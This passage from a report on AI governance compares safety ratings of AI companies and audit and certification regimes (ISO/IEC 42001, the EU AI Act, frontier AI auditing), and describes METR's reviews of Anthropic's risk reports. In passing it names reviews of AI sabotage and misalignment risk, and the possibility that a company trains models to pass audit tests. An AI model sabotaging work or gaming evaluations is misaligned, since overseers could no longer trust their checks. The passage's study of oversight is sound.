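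Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators within each area as they liked. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, on the American scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0. The comparison below uses scores from the previous edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
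| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | — | F |

The highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text, so the letter grades deserve little weight. The changes for the top three companies are too small to interpret, because between editions two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The drops of about half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to a change of graders, though part of xAI's may reflect its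 failure to return the survey, since returning it is one of the indicators.

Existential safety was the weakest area, with no grade above D+. The panel also found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. It criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

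In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that companies' practices were "below the bar set by emerging standards", including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It said the missing basics included independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. It was milder on this point in its July key findings, where it wrote that companies had published fuller frameworks but that these "have weak teeth". Both statements are expert judgements. For the 2026 edition, the panel received a list of relevant provisions from the code and American state laws only as background, and nobody checked the companies against it clause by clause.

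The index and the SaferAI study do not independently confirm each other, because the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety framework grades, although its own panel did the grading. Both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest but differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind comes next. SaferAI's 34% would be a failing grade at most American schools, whereas the panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−. The frameworks had changed between the two assessments, but a more likely reason for the difference is that SaferAI compared companies with nuclear power stations, while the index gave its experts more room to decide what a good framework looks like.

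The institute also campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and one of the seven panellists leads an advocacy group. Some of the indicators reflect this position, giving companies credit for supporting safety legislation or for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes a bill may still test its models well. These indicators are all in the information-sharing area, which is a sixth of the overall score, so a sceptical reader can ignore that area and use the others.

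### Safety frameworks against international standards

Both ratings use criteria that researchers wrote. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) instead compares companies' frameworks with published international standards. The group, led from the University of Oxford, chose the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta because they were among the most established. It compared them with ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI; ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety; and ISO 14971, for medical devices. Three of the 23 authors work at SaferAI.

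The comparison has no scores. It goes through the steps of risk management and describes what each kind of document asks for.

| Step | What the standards add | What the safety frameworks add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning responsibility | Top management is accountable and must provide enough resources | Channels for reporting incidents and breaches of the framework |
| Setting limits | Reasons for each limit, tied to likelihood and severity | Specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
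| Finding risks | A broad search that records what the organisation doesn't know | Methods suited to AI, such as hostile testing |
| Analysing risks | Several techniques, combined into an estimate of risk | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones |
| Choosing safeguards | A justified plan and a check on the risk that remains | Measures such as misuse filters and staged release |

Aviation authorities and AI safety frameworks differ most clearly in how they set limits. Aviation authorities accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A safety framework typically describes a capability instead, such as giving a novice serious help with a weapon, and attaches safeguards to it. The developer can test for the capability, but the result does not show how likely a disaster is. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether a "level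 4" danger represents the same amount of risk in biology as in automated research.

ISO 14971 is also more explicit than Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks about how to use evidence from similar products. It lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar medical device only if the manufacturer has systematically examined how the differences could affect safety. Meta and Anthropic also compare a new model with earlier or similar ones to decide how much testing it needs, but their frameworks don't make clear whether they examine the differences in this way.

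The standards have gaps too, which a percentage score would hide. A developer could follow ISO 31000 carefully and never test whether its model can break into a computer network, because the standard doesn't specify which risks to look for. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and several generations of models can appear in that time. The standards also assume that a product has an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

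The comparison shows which requirements are missing from a framework, which would help anyone drafting a standard for these models. It doesn't measure how many requirements any company meets in practice, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge several times that companies may do internally what their frameworks omit.

### Monitoring in 480 reported incidents

Much less is known about ordinary companies such as Larkfield. Consultancies and software vendors publish surveys in which managers rate their own company's readiness for AI regulation, but these surveys measure how confident managers are, and the firms running them often sell products or services meant to improve readiness. Researchers have tried to find more direct evidence in public records.

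*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. From 1,365 incidents, the study selected 480 from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of systems in use, excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. Software then searched the reports for keywords and other signs that the organisations had taken the steps described in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

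| What the researchers looked for | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring after release (AI Act) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A formal report of a serious incident (AI Act) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied this duty |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or shutdown (NIST) | Evidence in 57.5% |
| Compliance with the GDPR | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

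"Non-compliance", the researchers' term for the 77.1%, is too strong. The Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the high-risk rules have not begun to apply. The researchers apply this duty to all 480 incidents, including those that happened before the Act existed, so most of these organisations could not have breached it.

The evidence also doesn't reliably show what the organisations did. Suppose a newspaper reports that Larkfield's tool ranked good nurses last. The journalist would probably interview the nurses and the hospital, and have little reason to mention that Larkfield reviews 400 applications every quarter. The software would then find no sign of monitoring and record a failure. If Larkfield's quarterly review caught the problem first, it might never appear in a newspaper or the database.

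This selection also affects the study's comparison between incidents found by internal monitoring and those found by others. Internal monitoring caught only 24 of the incidents (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts brought the rest to light. Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5% were rated at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the rest. But the rating partly depended on how the incident came to light, so an organisation that found its own problem had already supplied evidence of monitoring. The comparison is therefore nearly circular and can't show that monitoring improves compliance in general.

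Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database underrepresents problems that companies find and fix themselves, and that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgement. They have not yet compared the software's labels with those of human experts, so its error rate is unknown. The study does support the narrower conclusion that public records of AI failures seldom show whether anyone was monitoring the system.

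### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest website for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications. Each project can have a descriptive page called a card. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million cards for references to the Act. They included projects created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

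The search found 2,000 cards. Two people independently sorted each card into a category, and they agreed on about 95% of them. After they removed false matches (many were about Arosi, a language with the code "aia") and cards that were not in English, 1,394 remained, or about 0.03% of all the cards searched. Of these, 1,012 described models, 211 described datasets and 171 described applications.

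The largest category, with 1,128 cards, was statements about compliance and responsibility. Some owners wrote that their model complied with the Act, and others that users in the EU were responsible for following it. These statements were usually a few sentences long, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that they focus on who is responsible rather than how anyone complies. The researchers did not divide the category further, so they can't say how many cards explain how a project complies. They also did not check how many cards came from the same owner, so an organisation that pasted the same paragraph into a hundred cards would be counted a hundred times.

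Nine cards included an argument that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner reasoned that the model had used too little computing power in training to count as general-purpose. That threshold comes from non-binding Commission guidelines and is not in the Act's definition. Duties can still apply to a model outside the definition if somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

The researchers found 15 discussions in which users alleged that someone else's project breached the Act, but one person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three. Public scrutiny of this kind is unlikely to replace audits.

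Many of the 99.97% of projects that don't mention the Act probably have few or no duties under it, so the low number of mentions doesn't show that they are breaking the law. For example, the developer of a free, open-source general-purpose model without systemic risk has to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and it can publish both without mentioning the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also say that whether a project mentions the Act doesn't prove whether it complies.

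Two smaller studies checked what dataset and model cards contain. Kapitsaki examined 11,682 cards for popular datasets and found that only 3.47% described where the data came from and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the EU AI Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information.

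These results come closer to measuring the gap, although most people who publish such datasets and models have no legal duty to fill it. Larkfield would have that duty, so if it trained its tool on a dataset with an empty card, it would have to find out where the data came from and whom it described before it could argue that the data suited the hospital's applicants.

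## How auditors test a claim of compliance

An auditor can ask a company for a record and see whether it exists, which outside researchers mostly can't do. Suppose a hospital group will buy Larkfield's tool only if the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system. Larkfield hires a certification body, which sends two auditors.

### Two stages and a certificate

The general rules for such audits are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. It divides the first audit into two stages.

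At stage 1 the auditors mostly read Larkfield's documents. They check whether the documents cover the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and whether the company has planned its internal audit and management review. They also decide whether Larkfield is ready for stage 2. Larkfield can fix any weakness they find before it becomes a nonconformity.

The auditors also settle the certificate's scope, which buyers often overlook. If Larkfield defines the scope as tools for hiring software engineers, it will get a valid certificate that doesn't cover the nursing version.

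At stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They might ask an engineer how she releases a new version before they show her the written procedure. They choose some of last year's releases themselves and ask for the records of each. They also trace one system from start to finish. For version 3.0, they could begin with the accuracy requirement and ask for the risk that led to it, the validation plan, the results, the exact build the engineers tested and the approval to release it.

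Auditors also benefit from tracing a system backwards, from the build on the hospital's server to its test results. This can uncover a release with no paperwork, which they would never find by starting from the paperwork.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One unsigned test report out of five is probably minor. If three out of five releases went out before validation was finished, the nonconformity is major because the release procedure isn't controlling releases. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one.

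Larkfield has to correct each fault and remove its cause. Signing the report corrects the fault, but the company might also need to change its software so that nobody can file an unsigned report. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body can accept a plan. For a major one, it must verify that the remedy is in place before it issues a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, Larkfield has to repeat stage 2. Somebody who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

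The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system but always includes earlier nonconformities and complaints. A full recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate before then, or reduce its scope.

### Rules for the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for anyone who certifies AI management systems. The details below come from the final draft of January 2025, so the published wording may differ.

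Much of the draft concerns competence. The audit team needs to know AI terms and methods, the relevant law and the client's industry. One person need not know all of this, so the certifier could pair someone who has built language software with someone who knows how hospitals recruit. Without the second auditor, the team might not think to ask about career gaps. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) similarly explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this is a new certification market.

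A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. During an audit, it can point out that Larkfield has no test for new application forms, but it can't design the test, because it would then be auditing its own work the following year.

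The draft also sets rules for how long an audit must take, based partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. These rules make it harder for a certifier to win customers by offering a quick audit. The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. The insurance covers damage from breaches of ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability, so it isn't meant to compensate a nurse whom the tool wrongly ranked last.

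### What a sample misses

Auditors can't read everything, and a small sample can easily miss a serious fault. Suppose Larkfield made 26 releases last year and skipped validation for three of them. If the auditors pick five releases at random, the chance that they miss all three is:

(21 × 20 × 19) ÷ (26 × 25 × 24) ≈ 51%

With ten releases it is still about 22%. A clean sample of five is therefore weak evidence that Larkfield always validates.

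Auditors can improve their odds of finding a problem by picking releases that went out just before a sales deadline, or those with the shortest time between the last code change and the launch. They could also have software check all 26 releases for a missing validation report, then read a few of the reports closely. None of this helps much against a company that forges its records, since an ordinary certification audit is better at finding carelessness than fraud.

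### The AI Act's two routes

The AI Act has two procedures of its own for the high-risk uses it lists, and they differ mainly in who judges the evidence.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges | Certification body | The provider | Notified body |
| Subject | Management system | Quality management system and technical documentation | Quality management system and technical documentation |
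| Testing of the AI system | Not normally | The provider's own tests | The notified body can demand more tests or run its own |
| Result | Certificate for three years | Provider's declaration of conformity | Certificate for up to four years, then the provider's declaration |
| Later checks | Visits at least once a year | Provider's own monitoring | Periodic audits and approval of relevant changes |

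Larkfield can use internal control, as can providers of most other systems on the list. It must examine its quality management system and technical documentation, and verify that how it developed the tool and how it will monitor it match the documentation. It then signs the declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

A notified body has much more power over a provider than a certifier does. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the training data, and also the trained model if it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking.

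This route matters most for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover the essential requirements. As of December 2026 they can't meet this condition, because the only standard the Commission has cited, EN 18286, is about quality management. A company would therefore need a notified body even if its face recognition system were excellent. If the missing standards arrive before the rules begin in December 2027, the company will be able to choose internal control. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider still needs a notified body for the restricted part. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

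The 2026 amendments postponed these duties but kept the two routes. They also added a list of codes, the European Union's *Annex XIV* (2026), which defines the types of AI system that each notified body may assess. A body with a code for one type can't automatically assess another. The total number of notified bodies is therefore of little use to a face recognition company, which should instead look for its own code in the public list that the European Commission must keep up to date under *Article 35*.

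The company may have few notified bodies to choose from. Member states must first appoint the authorities that designate these bodies, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states were behind.

Internal control limits the damage from this shortage of assessors, because most providers on the Act's list don't have to wait for an outside assessment. But a recruitment tool can also harm people, and it gets no outside check before release. The other remedy is to train more assessors, which takes years to do well.

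### When validation is unfinished

Auditors often arrive before a product is ready. Suppose they visit Larkfield just after version 3.0 has failed its first validation. The lower end of the confidence interval for applicants with a career gap was 84.7%, below the 85% limit, and the engineers are now retraining the tool. The auditors will accept unfinished work if Larkfield can show that it knows what is unfinished and can keep it away from customers.

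The table shows two sets of records that Larkfield might have produced from exactly the same test.

| Auditor's question | Good audit trail | Bad audit trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the status of validation? | "Not validated: failed for career gaps, 14 April" | "Validation substantially complete" |
| Who owns the open risk? | Head of engineering, with a new test due on 30 June | "The engineering team", with no date |
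| When did Larkfield set the limit? | Plan of 2 March sets it at 85% | Results report of 15 April gives it as 84%, and no earlier document mentions one |
| Who may use this version? | Two testers, on past applications only | Anyone with a sales demonstration account, including on live vacancies |
| Can anyone stop the release? | Head of quality refused a release request on 16 April | Procedure names a release board that has never met |

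The dates in the third row are probably the most revealing. The tool passes with a limit of 84%, and without the plan of 2 March nobody could show that Larkfield had ever intended a stricter one. Auditors therefore check the file's history as well as the date typed on its first page.

To check whether somebody can stop a release, an auditor can ask an engineer to try to install the failed version on the hospital's test server. The software should reject it. If it doesn't, the head of quality can block a release only if everyone else cooperates. The auditor can also ask about the last three times anyone refused a release. If a company releases an update every fortnight and has never refused one, its release check probably doesn't work, though it's possible that its engineers are very good.

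The good trail contains a failed test, an open risk and an argument between two managers, while the bad one contains no failures. Larkfield's sales staff might well prefer to show customers the bad trail because it is more flattering.

### Auditing the most capable models

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Act's two routes were written for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have no single intended purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a kind of audit that would suit these companies. It defines the audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both the verification and the evaluation depend on secure access to information that isn't public. The paper defines a frontier system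 as a general-purpose one that is no more than a year behind the best.

The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the rest. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected but not examine a more capable version that staff use with fewer safeguards. Or the company might switch on a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part.

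They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to trust an audit. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
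| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, authority to examine anything | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million a year |

An audit's assurance level (AAL) describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

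At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, compare release decisions with the written policy, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

Companies will worry about leaks, so auditors could work on company premises or on devices the company monitors. But the company should not be able to watch the tests, or it could train its next model to pass them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Their findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

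To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States.

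Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI developers and would gain from a larger market for audits. These co-authors are also among the few people who have tried this work.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models. Brundage and colleagues count its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1. For the review, Anthropic shared drafts of its report both with and without redactions.

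In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI had considerably accelerated its research, but by less than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause.

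METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

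The public sentence was literally defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it understated the acceleration, because a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 and not realized how near the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

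The review was part of a larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, including scores for unreleased models. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

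Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could describe where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

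By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from a smaller review the previous month, though it could have vetoed publication altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The two cases suggest a trade-off for confidential reviews, in which a company will want to withhold more from publication when the auditor sees more.

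The November investigation probably falls between the first two levels of Brundage and colleagues' scale. Its length and interviews fit AAL-2, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A regulator who had read both versions of the August report could have asked about the wording at the time.

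### Who pays the auditor

A long-standing objection to private auditing is that companies pay their own auditors. If the certifier fails Larkfield, it may lose the fees from several years of surveillance visits, and Larkfield can look for a more lenient certifier. Notified bodies also charge the providers they assess. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

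ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from selling advice to the companies they certify, but certifiers still want those companies to pay for next year's audit. Accreditation is a stronger check, because a certifier that loses it loses all its customers, while one that fails a company risks losing only that customer. But it works only if someone inspects the certifiers closely enough to catch the lenient ones.

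METR took no fee but still depended on Anthropic, which decided what METR could see and publish. For frontier models, paying auditors from a common fund would therefore solve only part of the problem. Auditors also need a legal or contractual right to the evidence, so that they don't lose access after an unwelcome report.

A management audit could still pass an unsafe product even if the auditor were paid differently. Product tests alone can't replace the audit, because they reveal little about how carefully the company will test the next version. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to use the management certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid testing the same thing twice.

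The hospital group can make a similar check without any scheme. It should ask Larkfield for the validation report on nursing applications as well as the certificate, because the auditors may have traced a different release.

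## What regulated sectors allow before an AI system is validated

The validation report the hospital group wants may not exist yet, and Larkfield may need the group's help to write it. Past applications show whether the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but not what recruiters do once they see its ranking. Finding that out requires some recruiters to use the tool before anyone knows whether it works.

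By default, regulators don't allow an AI system to be sold or used before it is validated. Once the EU's high-risk rules begin in December 2027, a provider will need a conformity assessment to sell a high-risk system there, and EN 18286 requires the provider to finish validation before release. In the United States, a manufacturer needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI-enabled medical devices. California requires a permit before a car may drive itself on public roads, and American banks normally validate a model before they rely on it. But all of these sectors have exceptions, because some evidence comes only from real use.

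### Sandboxes, live tests and emergencies under the AI Act

The AI Act has three exceptions, each with its own conditions.

| | Regulatory sandbox | Real-world test outside a sandbox | Emergency derogation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who allows it | A national authority, which agrees a plan with the provider | The market surveillance authority, whose silence for 30 days normally counts as approval | The market surveillance authority |
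| Needed first | A sandbox plan | A testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent | An exceptional reason, such as protecting life, and a finding that the system meets the essential requirements |
| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, plus six more if the provider explains why | Until the provider completes the conformity assessment |
| What ends it early | A significant risk that nobody can reduce | A serious incident that the provider can't remedy | A finding that the authorisation was unjustified |

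CMS describes a regulatory sandbox as a supervised environment in which providers can develop, train, test and validate a system, including under real-world conditions where appropriate. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does there, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the provider gets a report that assessors must take into account favourably. The report does not give a presumption of conformity, so the provider must still complete the ordinary assessment.

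Every EU member state was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, and let the Commission's AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to small companies. CMS expected the EU-wide sandbox to open in 2028.

Larkfield could also test its tool at the hospital without joining a sandbox. The original Act allowed such testing only for the uses it listed, such as recruitment, and the Commission proposed adding AI in regulated products. The extended rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

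The hospital must be able to reverse or disregard anything the tool recommends. It can't easily reverse a rejection once it has given the job to someone else, so recruiters would probably have to read every application and decide whom to interview before acting on the ranking. Applicants must also be free to refuse or withdraw without disadvantage. Many will wonder whether they could lose the job by refusing. Those who have taken time out to raise children may be the most reluctant to agree, and the test would then leave out the people Larkfield most needs to learn about.

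The time limit could also be too short. Suppose the hospital receives 600 nursing applications in six months, 240 of them from people with a career gap, and half of that group consents. If the tool agrees with the panel on 90% of these 120 applicants, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 120), or about 5.4 points. The lower end of the confidence interval is then 84.6%, just under Larkfield's 85% minimum. If another six months doubled the number of applicants and agreement stayed at 90%, the lower end would be 86.2% and the tool would pass.

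Until the high-risk rules take effect, the Act requires more of a company that wants to test its system before selling it than of one that starts selling right away.

The emergency derogation is much narrower, and a recruitment tool would almost never qualify for it. During a flood, for example, an authority could let a rescue service use software that ranks emergency calls while the software's provider completes the conformity assessment. In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start using a system before they have permission, but they must request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they have to stop at once and discard the system's outputs. The derogation postpones the assessment procedure but not the essential requirements, so it doesn't help a provider whose system is known to fall short of them.

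### Experimental medical devices

An American manufacturer can test an unauthorised device on patients under an investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk, the manufacturer needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. The manufacturer has to submit earlier test results and a study plan. If the FDA does not respond within 30 days, the study can begin once the board agrees. For lower-risk devices, the board's approval is normally enough.

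Patients must give informed consent. The manufacturer must label the device as investigational, may not promote it as safe or effective, and may charge only enough to recover its costs. If an unexpected harmful effect turns out to pose an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer has five working days to stop the parts of the study that present it.

Developers of AI software often don't need such a study. They can run the software on stored scans, or on new ones while hiding its output from the doctors. This is cheap and puts patients at little risk, but it has the same weakness as Larkfield's tests on past applications, because it doesn't show how doctors behave when the software disagrees with them.

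### Approving updates in advance

Manufacturers want to keep retraining AI software, but under ordinary rules a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer include future changes in the first application so that the FDA can authorise them with the device, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

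In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises the December 2024 version of the guidance). The optional "pre-determined changes" in draft EN 18286 work in much the same way.

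Pellworth, a fictional manufacturer, sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist reads them first. Its plan allows up to four retrained versions a year, for adults only and with the same makes of scanner. Pellworth must test each version on 600 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,400 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90% for the share of collapsed lungs found and at least 85% for the share of other X-rays correctly left unflagged.

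| | Authorised version | Update A | Update B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lungs found | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Lower end of interval (limit 90%) | 91.0% | 92.1% | 95.6% |
| Other X-rays correctly left unflagged | 88% | 88% | 85% |
| Lower end of interval (limit 85%) | 86.3% | 86.3% | 83.1% |
| Result | Authorised | Pass | Fail |

Pellworth can release update A without asking the FDA again, but not update B, even though B finds more collapsed lungs than any earlier version. In a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, B would miss an average of 0.6 of them per 1,000 X-rays instead of 1.4, but would raise about 147 false alarms instead of 118, or roughly 37 more for each additional collapsed lung it finds. Some radiologists would accept that and others would start ignoring the flags. The FDA has not judged this trade-off, so Pellworth would have to justify it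 in a new application. It would also need a new application to use the software on children, however well it performed, because the plan covers only adults.

A manufacturer could still exploit a plan like this by testing many versions until one passes. Suppose a version that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If Pellworth tested 20 such versions and the results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new X-rays for each one.

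Pellworth judges the results itself. The FDA sees the method and the limits in advance, but it may not see the test of update A unless it inspects Pellworth's records. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality system duties, which matter more when nobody outside the company checks each version.

### What authorisation proves

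The FDA can authorise an AI-enabled device that nobody has tested on patients. Nearly all such devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, under which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older product may lack rigorous clinical validation, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for half of the devices at the time of authorisation, while the documents for another quarter stated that nobody had done such a study.

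Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, asked whether this matters for safety. They matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records from November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. (This does not mean that 43% of devices failed in their first year. Fewer than 4% had any recall by then.)

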